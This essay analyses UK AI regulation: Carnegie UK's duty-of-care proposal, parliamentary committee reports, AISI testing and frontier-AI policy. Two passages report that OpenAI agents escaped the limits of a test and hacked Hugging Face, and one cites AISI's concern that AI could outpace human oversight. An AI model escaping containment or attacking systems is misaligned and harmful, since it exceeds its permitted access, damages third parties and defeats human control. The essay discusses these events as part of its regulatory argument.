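Carnegie UK complained that campaigners, academics and victims' groups had been absent from the Vallance review and the plans for that autumn's AI summit, and barely appeared in the white paper. Their absence mattered because users and victims' groups often learn of a harm before the company does, and because the duty of care that Woods and Perrin designed relied on civil society to help choose the tests for harm. In 2024 the UK government promised to work closely with civil society, but it described the members of its new steering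 committee as representatives of government and regulators.

### The call for an AI Bill and a single regulator

In February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation to protect people from harm caused by AI, Computer Weekly reported. Carnegie UK had identified both needs in 2023.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and took more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, described the law as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It also found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and less able to identify risks.

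In its announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee explained that the laws that could cover AI apply mainly once an organisation starts using a system. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that are too dangerous. The testing duty in section 6 of the 1974 Act is an exception, but it would not help someone whom an AI system had treated unfairly because of their race.

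The committee asked for an AI Bill that would place heavier obligations on riskier systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Uses such as shopping and planning social events would face light requirements, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The Bill would ban some uses, including the use of software to infer people's emotions. Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, to a degree that depended on their role and how serious the risk was. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches.

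Parts of this resemble Carnegie UK's proposals. Carnegie UK also wanted both developers and deployers to have duties, and the committee preferred broad principles in the Act, with the detail in codes that a regulator can update. But Carnegie UK thought existing law made a new AI Act unnecessary and that a new regulator would hinder the other regulators. Prior approval also conflicts with ILGRA's approach, which lets a company proceed while the evidence is uncertain.

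The committee has the better argument about a regulator, at least for developers. In the example of the bank, the hospital and the employer, three regulators oversee the organisations that use the model, but none is clearly responsible for the company that built it. A central body could collect evidence from all three and require the developer to act. It would not need to replace the FCA or the health regulators, which would still know more about lending and medicine. The confusion that Carnegie UK and the government feared could well arise if the new body also supervised deployers, because a bank might then receive conflicting instructions.

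Another committee has since come closer to Carnegie UK's central idea. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm as one of five approaches that may all be necessary. The others were targeted legislation, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation. Carnegie UK had hoped that a general duty would by itself achieve much of what the other four are meant to do.

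The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Three days later, representatives of ten organisations complained in a *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published by the Open Rights Group, that it had not appeared. The reply came on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers were therefore still relying on the white paper's basic arrangement more than three years later, despite a change of governing party. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had told MPs in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before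 the UK legislated further, and the government has set no timetable for an AI Bill.

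## How does the proposal differ from UK policy centred on frontier AI?

In its March 2023 white paper, the government considered it premature to regulate foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. But it was soon working on a separate policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That policy has relied on expert testing and the cooperation of a few developers. Carnegie UK wanted those developers to have the same kind of legal duty as any other company whose products can cause harm.

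### From the taskforce to a promised law

In 2023 the UK government set up a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to build its own technical expertise. That November it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. For the summit it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good safety practices that left companies to decide which ones applied to them.

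The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its researchers test whether models have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyber attack. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test new models before release, but AISI has no legal power to require this. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given AISI access. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

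A minister gave a more positive account in May 2026, telling MPs that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to Westminster Brief. But "engaged with" could mean much less than a full test, and companies that cooperate now can later stop.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had received Carnegie UK's last submission, reported on large language models in February 2024. It thought the government was focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. It wanted ministers to do more about near-term security and social risks, and also to promote the technology's benefits. The law firm Burges Salmon says the committee wanted better safeguards against harms involving discrimination, bias and data protection, among others. The committee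 also asked for some regulators to have powers to investigate and penalise companies, and for a legal review of liability (techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*).

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill on frontier AI's risks to public safety, which the government was then drafting. No such bill has reached Parliament. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 ministers were struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks to address.

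In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

On 29 November, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and proposed four principles: humans should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers'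 work, and AI should serve good ends.

He did not commit to new laws, as Khan pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

### Carnegie UK's position on foundation models

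Carnegie UK criticised the taskforce and the summit mainly for leaving people out. In June 2023 it complained that the taskforce had invited only people with technical skills to apply, using a Google form that seemed to have circulated "in haste" on the social media networks of the government's AI adviser. In September it added that when the Lords committee asked the taskforce's chair why the advisory board had no ethicist or civil society representative, the chair could name only a medical professional. It predicted that the Prime Minister would not achieve credible global leadership through the summit unless he invited civil society. The government eventually invited some civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute.

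Carnegie UK supported expert testing and, in June 2023, proposed an international testing institute. AISI partly fits that proposal because it belongs to the government and not to AI companies, but it is a national body and needs companies' goodwill. If it criticised a developer in public, it might lose access to that developer's next model. Carnegie UK also wanted HSE to have enough money to enforce suppliers' duty to test AI under the 1974 Act, which would have given testing legal force.

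Carnegie UK told the Lords that its approach suited both the development and the use of foundation models. It therefore saw no need to treat frontier developers as a separate class, although it accepted that some sectors might need extra rules for particular risks.

| | UK frontier policy so far | Carnegie UK's duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The most capable general-purpose models | AI of any capability that could harm people |
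| Harms | Mainly threats to public safety, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Harm to workers, customers, third parties and society, with no settled list |
| Who is bound | No one in law; some developers cooperate | Developers and deployers |
| When action starts | Mainly before release, if AISI has access | During development, then throughout use |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, with a regulator to enforce it |

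Labour's promised law would have changed the last row of the table, at least for the largest developers. The two approaches would still have differed over which systems and harms the law should cover.

### Which gaps could a general duty fill?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the case for specific rules in November 2026, in *Guardrails for growth*. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

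1. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containing and internally using models before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
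7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are insufficient.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A bare duty of care would help with the fourth and fifth gaps, because a developer would have to assess and reduce risks from the start. Besides imposing general duties, the 1974 Act lets HSE's inspectors enter premises, examine equipment and documents, and order a company to stop an activity that risks serious injury. Employers also have to report serious accidents and some near misses. Giving an AI regulator similar powers could do much to fill the gaps on access, incidents and halting deployment. Redress would still be missing if Parliament also copied the Act's bar on lawsuits over its general duties.

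The first gap is harder to fill. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a biology student much more help with making a dangerous pathogen than a search engine would. The usual test weighs the burden of a further precaution against its benefit, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an epidemic. The developer would also be making the first judgment while racing its competitors. A frontier law could set the limit in advance, for example by forbidding the release of any model that gives this much help until its safeguards pass specified tests. The committee thought that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

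British safety law has dealt with a similar problem before. The 1974 Act's general duties already applied to offshore oil platforms in July 1988, when explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Ministers then used the same Act to require each operator to submit a safety case, a document showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and an installation could not operate until HSE had accepted it. Piper Alpha shows the risk of relying on a general duty alone to prevent rare disasters, but the safety case rules support Carnegie UK's view that stricter requirements can be built on a general duty.

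A safety case for a frontier model would be much harder to write. Engineers know a good deal about how gas burns, whereas AISI has found that current AI safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A regulator might have to refuse a model simply because its developer could not show that it was safe.

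### Proceeding "at risk" when harm is irreversible

Carnegie UK's precautionary principle lets an activity proceed "at risk", which is sensible if harm appears early, stays limited and leaves the company time to change course. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up the chance to correct it, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers because their open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

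Carnegie UK saw part of this problem in 2023, when it listed "forbearance in releasing code" among the costs that developers should bear. It did not explain when a developer would have to hold back, or whether a regulator could require this. One solution would be to demand more evidence of safety when a release is harder to reverse. A developer could offer a model from its own servers while it watched for harm, and publish the weights only if the results were good. This would delay the benefits of open weights, which let small companies adapt a model cheaply and outside researchers examine it.

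Rules on release would not be enough by themselves, because AI systems can also cause harm while a company is testing them. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during a test. A duty of care that applied throughout development would cover how a company runs such tests, which is an advantage of Carnegie UK's approach over any scheme built around a single check before launch. A developer would also need strong containment in place before testing began.

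### Developers outside the UK

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Reynolds cited this as a reason not to legislate alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds told the BBC a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models.

His objection applies most strongly to compulsory pre-release tests, because a foreign developer could avoid them by not offering its model in Britain. It is weaker against a general duty that also binds deployers, since a British bank or hospital cannot avoid UK law so easily. The 1974 Act also places duties on importers, so a company that brings in a foreign robot for use at work is responsible for its safety. It is much less clear who, if anyone, imports a model that runs on American servers and reaches British users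 over the internet.

Relying on deployers and importers is a weakness because they often know little about the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. The duty also would not protect a British hospital from a criminal abroad who attacked it using a foreign model.

Keeping the model off the British market would not stop that attack either, so the UK needs other countries' help with the most serious risks whichever approach it chooses. Burnham wants an agreement in 2027, when the UK will chair the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join.

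### What frontier rules would miss

Many harmful AI systems are far less advanced than frontier models. The police in the Bridges case used specialised facial recognition software. An employer might sort job applications with an old, cheap model, and a warehouse might set its workers' pace with a simple program. Labour's promised law would not have applied to any of these organisations, because it was aimed at the few companies building the most powerful models.

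Frontier tests can also miss harm from the models they cover. AISI might find that a model gives little help to hackers, and a warehouse company might then use that model to set a pace of work that injures people's backs. Under Carnegie UK's proposal, the company would be responsible for assessing how it uses the model.

The government's own definition of AI safety is broad enough to include such cases. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that the definition covers preventing and reducing accidental and deliberate harms from AI. However, the government has put most of its specialist effort into a much narrower set of risks. One reasonable argument for this focus is that a small expert team can study a handful of developers closely, while a regulator responsible for every use of AI would have to spread its staff thinly.

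### The Commons committee's duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's five "interlocking" approaches include both targeted rules for known risks, which would deal with many of the ten gaps, and a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. The committee thought that each approach would have limitations if the government pursued it alone.

The committee's duty resembles Carnegie UK's but is narrower because it covers only developers. Carnegie UK would also bind deployers, such as a hospital that uses a sound model for a task the model was not designed to do. The committee's wording may be stricter, though. A duty of care usually requires reasonable steps, whereas a duty to prevent harm, taken literally, would put a developer in breach whenever a criminal misused its model. Parliament would almost certainly limit the duty, most obviously by borrowing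 the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable".

Carnegie UK and the committee also differ on the duty's place in the law. Carnegie UK proposed it as the basis for any sector rules, while the committee gives it the same status as its other four approaches. Much as Carnegie UK did in 2023, the committee asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together. The committee's summary does not mention Carnegie UK, and the similarity alone is not evidence of influence.

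Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham on 30 November that his four principles echoed many of those in the report. They overlap with the report on independent checks and incident reporting, but none is a legal duty to prevent harm.
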